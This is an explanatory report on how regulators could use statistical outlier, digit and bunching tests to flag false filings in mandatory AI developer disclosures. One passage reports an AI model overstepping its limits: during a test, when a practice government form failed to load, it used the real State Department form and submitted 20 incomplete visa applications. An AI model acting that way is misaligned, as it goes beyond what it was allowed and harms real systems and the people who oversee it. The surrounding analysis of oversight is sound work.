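# Statistical screening for false reports in mandatory AI developer disclosures

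## What must AI developers report, and why might a report be false?

Statistical screening helps an authority decide which reports to check when it cannot check them all. Tax offices and financial regulators have long relied on it. A *screen* is a statistical rule that selects filings for closer inspection without proving that they are false, and a *flag* is the screen's signal that a filing should be inspected. The European Union and several American states now have laws requiring the companies that build the largest AI models to report how they trained them, what dangers they found and what went wrong. Each such company is a *filer*, meaning a company or person legally required to report to a regulator. Because the filers hold most of the evidence about their own systems and the authorities have small staffs, methods that pick out doubtful tax returns might also be useful for picking out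 doubtful AI filings.

In a hypothetical case, a developer in Europe trains a language model with 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the number of steps used to train a model is its *training compute*. The EU's AI Act requires a developer that exceeds 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties. The developer's records show 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 8% below the true figure, and it does not notify the Commission.

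The lower figure could be an honest error, if an engineer lost the log of a restarted run and added up what was left. It could also result from a lawful choice of method, if the company estimated compute from the size of the model and its data, as the rules allow, when counting chip-hours would have given a higher figure. Or the company may have known the full total and left out a late round of fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) because notification would have complicated a launch. Only this last case is *strategic misreporting*, which means reporting something the filer knows to be false or misleading in order to gain by it.

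The number on the form is the same in each case, so an inspector cannot tell from a flag on that number which of these things happened. The cases are also harder to separate than the example suggests. Suppose the company runs both estimates, finds one above the threshold and one below, and files the lower one without mentioning the other. The rules may permit each step. Whether the filing misleads depends on which estimate the company believed, and the filing contains no direct evidence of that.

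### The European Union

On 2 August 2025, the AI Act's duties began to apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission had published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) two weeks earlier. Providers that follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, record each model's details in the *Model Documentation Form*.

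Much of the form is prose, with recommended lengths from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on the training process. But a provider must also enter the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the amount of training data, the length of training in calendar days and in chip-days, the training compute, the energy used, and the computation that the finished model needs for a benchmark task. These quantities depend on one another, so a screen can check them against each other. For instance, the chip-days should be consistent with the training compute.

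The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, receives training compute to at least two significant figures, while national authorities receive only the order of magnitude. The AI Office could therefore tell how close the invented developer's 9.6 × 10^24 is to the threshold, but a national authority could not. Until the EU adopts binding rules on measurement, providers can choose how to measure compute, so the form has them describe their method. The EU also allows a 30% error margin in compute estimates, so a shortfall of 8% proves little by itself.

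A more basic obstacle is that a screen normally compares filings with one another, and the AI Office has no standing collection of them. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, companies that build on a model receive their share of the entries without asking, but the AI Office receives its share only on request. The request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and it may cover only entries strictly necessary for the task in hand. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. A blanket request for every provider's compute figures, made only to look for unusual values, would first have to meet the "strictly necessary" requirement.

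Providers must report one claim about compute to the Commission without being asked. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must then evaluate it, manage its risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. But a provider that understates its compute as below the threshold sends no notification, so the false figure stays in its own files until someone asks for it.

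For everything else, the Commission has to act. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets it require changes to the model or, at the extreme, its withdrawal from the market. Since 2 August 2026 it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include an incorrect or misleading answer to a request for information.

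### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million, including those of affiliates, are "large" frontier developers and have most of the duties.

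A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a model, it also publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

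None of these documents has to contain the training compute, even though that figure determines whether the law applies. A developer that escapes SB 53 by understating its compute therefore files nothing with California, so a statistical screen has no report to check. The definition also covers compute that a developer *intends* to use, so the deciding figure may be a plan. The legislature seems to have noticed the problem. Each year from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and one consideration is whether outsiders can verify which developers they cover.

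Incident reports have their own deadlines. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from internal use. The definition is narrow, covering theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its parameters) that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model's deception of its own developer that materially raises catastrophic risk.

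A recent episode illustrates what developers may not have to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. Nobody was hurt, and the episode probably does not count as a critical safety incident in California unless the model also deceived Anthropic in the way the act describes. If it does not count, a developer could leave it out of its reports there without making them false.

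SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A careless statement can therefore break the law even if the developer believed it, so the ban covers more than strategic misreporting. However, it does not seem to cover a false compute figure that has no bearing on risk or the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller developers must also report incidents truthfully, but they face no fine under the penalty clause if they do not, because it mentions only *large* frontier developers.

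### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold, the four items required in an incident report, and the ban on false statements with its good-faith exception. Like SB 53, it does not require a compute figure in any of the documents it lists.

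The differences mostly tighten the schedule. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Reports written in three days will often contain mistakes, and the act, like California's, allows amended reports, so a correction is weak evidence of dishonesty. Unlike in California, a large developer needs the regulator's agreement to submit risk summaries on a schedule other than every three months. The maximum penalty, which again applies only to large developers, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

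New York also has a register. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other material facts change. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts. A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, risks a further penalty of $1,000 a day. The portal for these filings opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It belongs to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

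The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to prepare a "coverage memorandum" that records the computing assumptions behind their view of whether the act applies to them. This would be the most valuable document for screening training compute, but the act's list of filings does not require developers to submit it.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the beginning of 2027. The Paypers (2026) describes its main addition as independent audits of safety compliance, so someone other than the filer will check the practices that the documents describe.

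### The federal government

No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the general rules that can apply instead. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

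After the visa applications came to light in October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates AI policy, declared that developers had a national security duty to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the published account did not specify how the government would monitor compliance or what sanctions would follow. The duty looked even less settled about a week later, when the task force's head, Jay Clayton, gave the visa case as a reason for *considering* mandatory reporting in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

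Federal agencies have published voluntary practices that define incidents more broadly. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their term "control incident" covers significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise the limits set by its operator, even if nobody is killed or injured. The visa applications seem likely to meet that definition. A developer could therefore include an event in a voluntary federal report and leave it out of its report to California without lying in either, and anyone comparing the two has to allow for this before suspecting a false report.

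### Numbers and prose

Numerical screens need numbers. The table sets out the main filings and marks what each contains.

| Filing | Recipient | When | Numbers | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | AI Office, and national authorities through it | On request | Parameters, data, training time, compute, energy, computation in use | Design, training process, data handling, methods of measurement |
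| EU notification | European Commission | Within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP | Training compute | Any argument that the model poses no systemic risk |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | The public | At or before release | Release date; test scores only if the developer includes them | Intended uses; for large developers, risk assessments and results |
| Internal-use risk summary (California, New York) | Office of Emergency Services; DIGIT | Every three months, unless another schedule applies | None required | The whole summary |
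| Incident report (California, New York) | Office of Emergency Services; DIGIT | 15 days; 72 hours | Date | Reasons and description, plus a yes-or-no item on internal use |
| New York disclosure statement | DIGIT | Before operating; renewal every two years | None about the model | Names, addresses, owners, contacts |
| White House demand | Federal government | "Immediately" | Unspecified | Unspecified |

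The European form contains the most detailed numbers, but the regulator does not routinely receive it. The filings that American states routinely receive consist almost entirely of words. A numerical screen in California or New York must therefore rely mostly on what an official can count from the outside, such as how many incidents a developer reports and how late it reports them.

### Reasons to misreport

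A developer just above a threshold gains by reporting less compute than it used. It does not have to notify the European Commission if it stays below 10^25 FLOP, or publish a framework and write quarterly summaries in California if it stays below 10^26. Developers also have a reason to hide incidents and failed safety tests, however much compute they used. Reporting these may prompt questions from a regulator or delay a release, and may drive away customers if the facts become public.

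The American penalties only weakly deter false reports. California's maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, and New York's $3 million is less than 0.6%. Fines for several violations would add up, and a public scandal could cost far more. But the fines alone would not deter a developer that expected a delayed launch to cost it tens of millions. The European maximum, at 3% of turnover or more, is a stronger deterrent.

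Customers and investors give developers the opposite incentive. To them, more compute and higher test scores suggest a better product, and thorough safety testing suggests a reliable supplier, so a developer can gain by overstating all of these. The pressure is strongest when regulators and customers read the same document. The California Legislature and New York State Senate texts both let a developer meet its transparency duties in its ordinary system card, which companies publish alongside a new model and prospective customers also read. The developer then has reason to make the model look both highly capable and harmless in the same card. A screen that searches only for suspiciously low figures would miss the overstated ones.

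Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. A developer could therefore describe a model's abilities modestly to the regulator and boastfully to customers, with little risk that an outsider would compare the two accounts. The regulator could still compare them, since it can read both.

This section reasons from the rules and does not measure how often developers lie. The one episode described above suggests candour, since Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself took the visa applications to the government. The incentives may also be changing. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an unconfirmed account on a software vendor's site, reports that the Super Intelligence Force is urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. If that is right, companies would have less reason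 to hide incidents and more reason to report trivial ones as a precaution, which would make the number of reports a poorer guide to the number of accidents.

### Who checks the reports

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design and disclose their own risk management while public bodies verify what they claim. So far, public bodies have limited capacity to do this. New York's DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

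Plans to strengthen it rely on people who examine models and documents. A new centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports California proposals of 18 November 2026 for wider incident reporting and for independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's development. These are recommendations and not yet law.

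Statistical screens do not appear in any of these arrangements. The reporting provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act direct the receiving office to review developers' incident reports but prescribe no method. Accounts of the New York portal from November 2026 mention registration, deadlines and framework reviews, but no statistical test. This does not prove that no AI regulator has announced a screen, and an office could run one without telling the filers.

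## How does an outlier screen turn a filing into a flag?

An *outlier* is a reported value far from the one predicted from comparable filings or related data. To find outliers, an analyst chooses which filings or data to compare a report with and uses them to predict the reported value. The difference between the reported value and the prediction is the *residual*. The analyst sets a cut-off for the size of the residual and flags any report beyond it.

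In an invented example, ten AI developers report their *utilisation*, the share of their chips' theoretical peak performance that they achieved in training. The percentages are 38, 41, 35, 44, 39, 42, 37, 40, 43 and 5. An official might treat the ten companies as peers, predict about 40 for each, and flag any report more than 10 points from its prediction. The last report has a residual of −35, so it gets a flag. The 10-point cut-off is arbitrary, and most of the methods below are ways of choosing a better one.

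Like any flagged value, the 5 may be false or true. The company may have left most of its arithmetic out of the total, which would lower the utilisation it calculates, or its hardware may have failed for weeks. False values can also look normal. In an example from Iglewicz and Hoaglin's *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (1993), a wrongly set instrument spoils four of twenty measurements, but only one of the four, a 17.64 among values near 7.5, looks odd.

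The two rates that matter for a screen are therefore the *detection rate*, which is the share of false filings it flags, and the *false alarm rate*, which is the share of truthful filings it flags. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* similarly says that measures of manipulated profits should detect manipulation when it is present and not when it is absent.

Lowering the cut-off catches more bad values but also flags more good ones. In a model that Iglewicz and Hoaglin use, good values follow a normal distribution (the bell-shaped curve) with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and bad values have the same centre but a standard deviation of 5. A cut-off of 3 on either side of the centre catches about 55% of the bad values and flags 0.3% of the good ones. A cut-off of 2 catches 69% and flags 4.6%. A regulator usually cannot do this calculation because it does not know how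 the values in false filings are distributed.

### Distance from peers

The simplest screen divides each residual by the standard deviation of the reports. The result is the *z-score*:

z = (x − mean) / s

A filing's z-score is the number of standard deviations its reported value lies above or below the mean. Many analysts flag z-scores beyond 3 in either direction, since only about 0.3% of values in a normal distribution lie that far out.

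The ten utilisation figures have a mean of 36.4 and a standard deviation of 11.4. The z-score of the 5 is (5 − 36.4)/11.4, or about −2.8, so a cut-off of 3 misses it. The 5 itself inflates the standard deviation, which would be only 2.9 if the official had left it out of the calculation.

A more extreme report would hardly change the result, since even a utilisation of 0 would have a z-score of −2.78. With n filers, no z-score can exceed (n − 1)/√n in size. To see why, suppose one report deviates from the mean by d. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so those of the other n − 1 filers add up to −d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then d²/(n − 1). The sum of all n squared deviations is therefore at least d² + d²/(n − 1), which equals d²n/(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 gives the smallest possible value of s², and dividing the size of d by the square root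 of that value gives (n − 1)/√n.

The largest possible z-score is 1.79 with five filers and 2.85 with ten, so a regulator with ten filers and a cut-off of 3 would never flag anyone. With eleven filers, a score can pass 3, but only if the other ten reports are nearly identical.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a *modified z-score* based on medians, which a few extreme values barely move:

modified z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

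The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the reports' distances from their median, ignoring sign. The factor 0.6745 puts the score on roughly the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data are normal. In the example, the median is 39.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so the reported value of 5 gets a score of 0.6745 × (−34.5)/2.5, or about −9.3. The recommended cut-off is 3.5.

This screen needs the least data of the five families, just one number from each of about ten comparable filers, but it still produces false alarms. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations of ten values from a normal distribution, a cut-off of 3.41 gave a false alarm rate of 10%. They describe this as a share of observations, but the figure only makes sense as the share of groups of ten in which at least one value is flagged.

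The screen will also flag truthful filers that differ from their peers, such as a company that uses unusual chips or trains an unusual kind of model. If the data are skewed, with many small companies and a few enormous ones, the enormous ones look like outliers on a scale designed for a bell curve. Taking logarithms first often solves this. If more than half the filers give the same answer, say 100%, the MAD is zero and the formula fails because it divides by the MAD.

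A comparison with peers also cannot detect a falsehood that all the peers share. If all ten developers multiplied their true figures by 0.8, every z-score and modified z-score would stay the same.

### Masking

Outliers can make each other look less extreme, an effect statisticians call *masking*. Suppose the developer that reported 43 had reported 6 instead, so that two of the ten figures are very low. The mean falls to 32.7 and the standard deviation rises to 14.6, so the z-score of the 5 shrinks from −2.8 to −1.9. The 6 scores −1.8. The modified scores are −7.5 and −7.3, so both reports are still flagged.

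By the same argument as for the earlier limit, if k of n filers report the same extreme value, their z-scores cannot exceed the square root of (n − k)(n − 1)/(kn). Two matching outliers can pass a cut-off of 3 only if there are at least 21 filers, and three need at least 31. Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools*, found a similar limit, though at smaller sample sizes, in a rule William R. Thompson published in 1935, which adjusts its cut-off to the sample size. If an analyst sets Thompson's rule to wrongly reject one good value in every ten samples, it can never reject more than one value in a sample smaller than 11, or more than two in a sample smaller than 22.

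An analyst who suspects several outliers but doesn't know how many can use the test described in NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, provided that the rest of the data are roughly normal. The analyst removes the most extreme value, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, and repeats this until they have removed a maximum number of values chosen in advance. The cut-off for each removed value depends on how many values were left when the analyst removed it.

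The modified z-score is reliable only when most filers are truthful. If six of the ten developers falsely reported figures near 5, the median would also be near 5, and the four honest companies would stand out. Many filers in one industry may well misreport strategically, since they face the same rules and temptations.

### Residuals from a regression

Peers often differ for obvious reasons. A developer with many users will probably discover more incidents than a developer with few, so comparing the raw counts would be unfair. Regression allows for this by predicting each report from other facts about the filer:

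predicted y = a + bx

residual = reported y − predicted y

Here y is the report, x is a fact such as the number of users, and the data determine a and b. Analysts can add more facts in the same way.

Suppose a regulator finds that companies report about 2 incidents plus 0.4 for every million users. A company with 100 million users should then report about 42. If it reports 12, its residual is −30. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 8, the company's report is 3.75 standard deviations below the prediction, even though 12 incidents might be an ordinary number across the industry.

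The method needs filings from enough companies to estimate a and b, and data on x that the filer has not also falsified. It flags honest companies when the model leaves out a good reason for a difference. The company with 12 incidents, for example, might have a safer product. Researchers have measured this problem in accounting, where analysts try to predict a firm's *accruals*, the part of its profit that has not yet arrived as cash. Fast-growing firms legitimately need more working capital to serve new customers, which raises their accruals. In *The effects of firm growth*, Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh found that models without a proper allowance for growth have high false alarm rates, particularly with quarterly data.

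Masking also occurs in regression. A large company with a false report can pull the fitted line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. The line then moves away from the honest companies, some of which may look suspicious. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, call this second effect *swamping*. Their remedy is to fit the majority of the data first and then measure every filer's distance from that fit. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) gives an example in which a robust method avoids both the masking and the swamping that occur with ordinary regression.

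### Unusual combinations of values

A filing can contain numbers that are each ordinary but do not fit together. In the EU's documentation form, for instance, developers that report more chip-days will normally report more energy too, so a filing with fairly high chip-days and fairly low energy might be suspicious even though neither number would be on its own.

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual a combination is, given how the values normally vary together. Its general formula is

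D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where x is the list of values in one filing, m is the list of averages, and S is a table of how much each value varies and how closely each pair moves together (the covariance matrix). The superscripts are matrix operations, which for just two values reduce to

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two z-scores and r is the correlation between the values, which runs from −1 to 1.

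Suppose chip-days and energy have a correlation of 0.9. A company 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of only 1.5, but one that is 1.5 above on chip-days and 1.5 below on energy has a distance of 6.7. The usual cut-off for two values is 2.7, which about 2.5% of truthful filings would exceed if the data were normally distributed. The screen would therefore flag the second company, which may have falsified a number or may have used a new and very efficient chip.

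Masking can be severe here because outliers distort both the averages and the correlations. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) demonstrates this with 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the wines, but a robust version clearly identified seven as outliers. The robust version searches for the most tightly clustered group of at least half the observations and calculates the averages and covariances from that group, so distant observations cannot influence them. However, Hubert and colleagues warn that the usual cut-off often flags too many observations, especially in small samples.

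These methods need many more filers than comparing a single number does. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five observations for every quantity. The European form asks for seven main quantities, so a robust screen of all seven would need more than 35 models. The ordinary distance works with fewer, but it has the same upper limit as the z-score, (n − 1)/√n. With ten filers the limit is 2.85, which is below the usual cut-off of 3.06 for three quantities, so no filing could be flagged whatever numbers it contained.

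### Digit tests

In many large collections of numbers, the first digit is more often a 1 than a 9. *Benford's law* gives the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The share is 30.1% for 1 and falls steadily to 4.6% for 9. People who invent numbers may not reproduce this pattern, so auditors compare the actual count of each digit with the expected count. The usual test adds up, over all nine digits,

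(actual count − expected count)² / expected count

If 240 of a trader's 1,000 declarations begin with 1 when Benford's law predicts 301, that digit alone adds about 12.4 to the chi-squared statistic. A total above 15.5 across all nine leading digits would occur by chance in about 5% of sets of honest declarations.

A digit test flags a whole collection of numbers and cannot identify which one is false. Testing the numbers together can be an advantage when a filer falsifies many entries slightly. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) uses such tests on customs declarations to find traders who repeatedly misreport, even if no single transaction looks odd.

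Honest data do not always follow the law. For customs data, Barabesi and colleagues suggest that a trader should have many transactions and at least one type of good for every five transactions. An honest importer buying one product at a fixed price would fail this condition and might well get a flag. Heavy rounding can also cause flags, although in their simulations only extreme rounding had a strong effect. The utilisation figures in the invented example could never follow the law, because a truthful company would almost always report a number beginning with 3 or 4.

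Hill (2020) proves in *A Widespread Error in the Use of Benford's Law* that data need not span several orders of magnitude to obey the law, though journalists and researchers often write that they must. A narrow range alone is therefore not a reason for an official to rule out a digit test, although many narrow data sets do fail to conform.

The larger obstacle for AI filings is the quantity of numbers. Durtschi, Hillison and Pacini (2004), in *The Effective Use of Benford's Law to Assist in Detecting Fraud*, warn auditors about accounts with too few entries. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, calculates how many numbers a test needs when false values have evenly distributed first digits. With 100 numbers, a filer could falsify more than a third of them before the expected result became statistically significant. If a quarter are false, the test needs about 245 numbers to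 detect it. With a million numbers, however, even 0.5% of stray values would trigger a flag, including for an honest filer with a slightly unusual business.

If each developer reported the seven main quantities in the European form once, the regulator would need filings from 35 developers to collect 245 numbers. A flag would then apply to all 35 as a group.

### Bunching at a threshold

When a rule applies above a threshold, false reports may pile up just below it. *Bunching* is an unusual concentration of reports just on the favourable side. A density test looks for it by comparing how common reports are immediately above and below the threshold. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, measures the difference as

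θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

where f₊ is the density (the concentration of reports) just above the threshold and f₋ is the density just below. Without bunching, θ should be close to zero. If reports are twice as common just below as just above, θ is about −0.69.

To estimate the densities, the analyst draws a histogram with narrow bars, none of which crosses the threshold. The analyst then fits a straight line to the bars on each side separately, giving the most weight to those nearest the threshold, and reads off the height at which each line meets it. The uncertainty of θ, its standard error, is

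√[(24 / 5nh) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)]

where n is the number of reports and h is the width of the window on each side. If θ is more than about two standard errors from zero, the test raises a flag.

Suppose 200 reports fall in the window below a threshold and 100 in the window above it, spread evenly on each side. The standard error is about 0.27, and θ is 2.6 standard errors below zero, which is enough for a flag. With 20 reports below and 10 above, the ratio is the same but the standard error is 0.85, so the regulator could not distinguish the bunching from chance. McCrary's simulations used between 1,000 and 50,000 observations and had false alarm rates of roughly 4% to 7%, close to the intended 5%. Very few AI companies are near any compute threshold, so a test of this kind has little data to use.

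A jump in the density does not show that anyone lied. McCrary simulates a training programme open only to people who earn below a set limit. Some people work part-time to qualify, which produces a clear jump at the limit even though every reported income is true. Similarly, a developer might train a smaller model to avoid the duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP. Its report would be truthful and lawful but would still add to the bunching.

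McCrary also applied the test to votes in the United States House of Representatives. He found a jump at the point where bills narrowly pass, even though the tally was accurate, presumably because members bargain before they vote.

The test can also miss manipulation if as many filers move their figures up across the threshold as move them down, because the changes cancel out. The flag applies to the whole group, so an official still has to decide which companies just below the threshold to inspect.

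### How many flags are correct?

Even a fairly accurate screen can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose a regulator receives 200 filings, 10 of them false, and its screen flags 70% of false filings and 5% of accurate ones. On average, it will flag 7 false filings and 9.5 accurate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False filings | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Truthful filings | 9.5 | 180.5 | 190 |
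| All filings | 16.5 | 183.5 | 200 |

On average, the screen flags 16.5 filings, of which 7 are false. Its *precision*, the share of flagged filings that are false, is therefore 42%. An official who treated every flag as proof of a false report would be wrong about 58% of the time.

The cause is the *base rate*, the share of all filings that are false. Because truthful filings are so much more numerous, a small percentage of them can outnumber a large percentage of the false ones. The general formula is

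precision = bd / [bd + (1 − b)a]

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. If only 1% of filings were false, the same screen would have a precision of about 12%. If 20% were false, it would be 78%.

A regulator rarely knows the base rate. Barabesi and colleagues explain that customs investigators detect very few violations compared with the number of transactions, but they check only a small minority of transactions, so many more violations may go undetected. A regulator that has just begun to receive AI filings has even less evidence for estimating the rate.

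A precision of 42% can still be useful. If inspectors chose 16 or 17 of the 200 filings at random, they would expect to find less than one false filing, whereas the screen leads them to seven. Whether this justifies flagging nine or ten honest companies depends on what happens after a flag. A request for a missing log is a small burden, but a public accusation could do serious damage.

A stricter cut-off would flag fewer truthful filings. If it reduced the false alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 50%, the screen would flag 5 false filings and about 2 truthful ones. Precision would rise to 72%, but the screen would miss half of the false filings.

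### Many checks at once

A filing contains many items, and each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. Pearson and Chandra Sekar recognised this in the 1930s. A rule that wrongly rejects 1% of good observations will discard, on average, one observation for every ten samples of 10, but ten observations from every sample of 1,000. Iglewicz and Hoaglin make a similar point about the largest value in a sample. A single value from a normal distribution has about a 0.1% chance of lying three or more standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of 100 values has a 12.6% chance.

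Suppose 12 developers each file 30 items, and the regulator screens every item with a test that has a 1% false alarm rate. That makes 360 checks and an expected 3.6 false flags even if every developer is truthful. If the checks are independent, each honest developer has a 26% chance of at least one flag, and the chance that no developer gets one is below 3%. In practice, related items tend to trigger false flags together, so the flags would cluster in fewer filings, but the expected number would still be 3.6. If officials also try several screens or peer groups and keep whichever result looks most suspicious, they will get more false flags.

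The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false flag by the number of checks. To keep that risk below 5% over 360 checks, the regulator would set the false alarm rate for each check at about 0.014%. For normal data with a known standard deviation, this raises the cut-off from 2.6 standard deviations to 3.8.

With 12 filers, the highest possible z-score is 3.2, so a regulator that applied the corrected cut-off to ordinary z-scores would never flag a filing. Modified z-scores have no upper limit, but they vary so much in small groups that cut-offs based on the normal curve are unreliable. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations, groups of ten needed a cut-off of 5.08 to keep the false alarm rate for a single item at 2.5%. Screening thirty items would require a much higher cut-off, which the regulator could estimate by simulating truthful filings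 from the same number of companies. The regulator could also decide in advance to check only the few items that a false report would be most likely to change.

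## What have screens found in financial filings?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects accounts from thousands of listed companies every quarter, so it has far more numbers to screen than any AI regulator. In his speech *Risk Modeling at the SEC*, Lewis (2012), then the agency's chief economist, described a screen the SEC was building, called the Accounting Quality Model. It would search for *earnings management*, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier than they were. Only some of these choices break the accounting rules.

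The model starts from a company's accruals, the part of its profit not yet received as cash. Older models predict accruals from ordinary facts about the business and attribute all the rest to managers' choices. If accruals equal 9% of a company's assets and the ordinary facts account for 4%, an older model would attribute the other 5% to managers, even if part of it came from something the model left out, such as fast growth.

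The SEC's version adds facts that might explain why managers would adjust the accounts, such as a loss of market share. It also adds possible signs that they are doing so, such as frequent changes of auditor, or reporting high profits to shareholders while choosing tax treatments that minimise taxable income. The model uses these facts to estimate the part of accruals that managers chose, and the SEC can then rank companies against others in their industry.

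Lewis gave no detection rate or false alarm rate. His staff tested the model on the SEC's past enforcement actions, a common test in this field. Those actions cover only the misreporting that the SEC found and decided to pursue, so a model could do well by flagging what the agency already tended to suspect. Lewis said that the model was far from being able to detect fraud, and that false alarms would burden the companies and the staff who investigated them. He also credited an earlier screen, which used performance data to select hedge fund advisers for review, with a number of successful cases. Nobody outside the SEC can calculate that screen's precision without the number of advisers it flagged.

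### The missing fours

Listed companies report earnings per share (EPS) to the nearest cent, so 22.4 cents becomes 22 and 22.5 becomes 23. A manager who finds an extra tenth of a cent can therefore sometimes raise reported EPS by a whole cent, which may be enough to match analysts' forecasts. In *Quadrophobia*, Malenko, Grundfest and Shen (2022) looked for this behaviour in the first digit after the decimal point of unrounded EPS, measured in cents. If nobody adjusted the accounts, each digit should appear about 10% of the time.

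The digit 4 appears too rarely in companies' quarterly results. Crossing Wall Street's *Wall Street Loves to Round Up* quotes a newspaper account of an early version of a study of nearly 489,000 quarterly results from 22,000 companies between 1980 and 2006. Fours made up 8.5% of the digits, compared with the 10% expected if all ten digits were equally common. If the results were independent, the standard error would be about 0.04 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

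Losses provide a useful check, because a company with a loss of 12.4 cents benefits from rounding *down*. In the online appendix to *Quadrophobia*, the pattern reverses for quarters with losses, with the digits 1 to 4 appearing more often than expected and 5 to 9 less often. An innocent explanation would have to account for this reversal too. The appendix also reports fewer fours when working-capital accruals are higher, but no link between fours and real changes to the business, such as cuts in research spending. This makes sense, since managers have little time to change the business between calculating the unrounded figure and publishing the result.

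Malenko and colleagues screen individual companies by scoring each one 1 if it had no fours in its last several profitable quarters and 0 otherwise. But an honest company can also have no fours by chance. If each digit has a 10% chance, the probability of no four in N quarters is 0.9^N, which is 66% for four quarters, 35% for ten and 1.5% for forty. A screen based on ten quarters would therefore flag about a third of honest companies.

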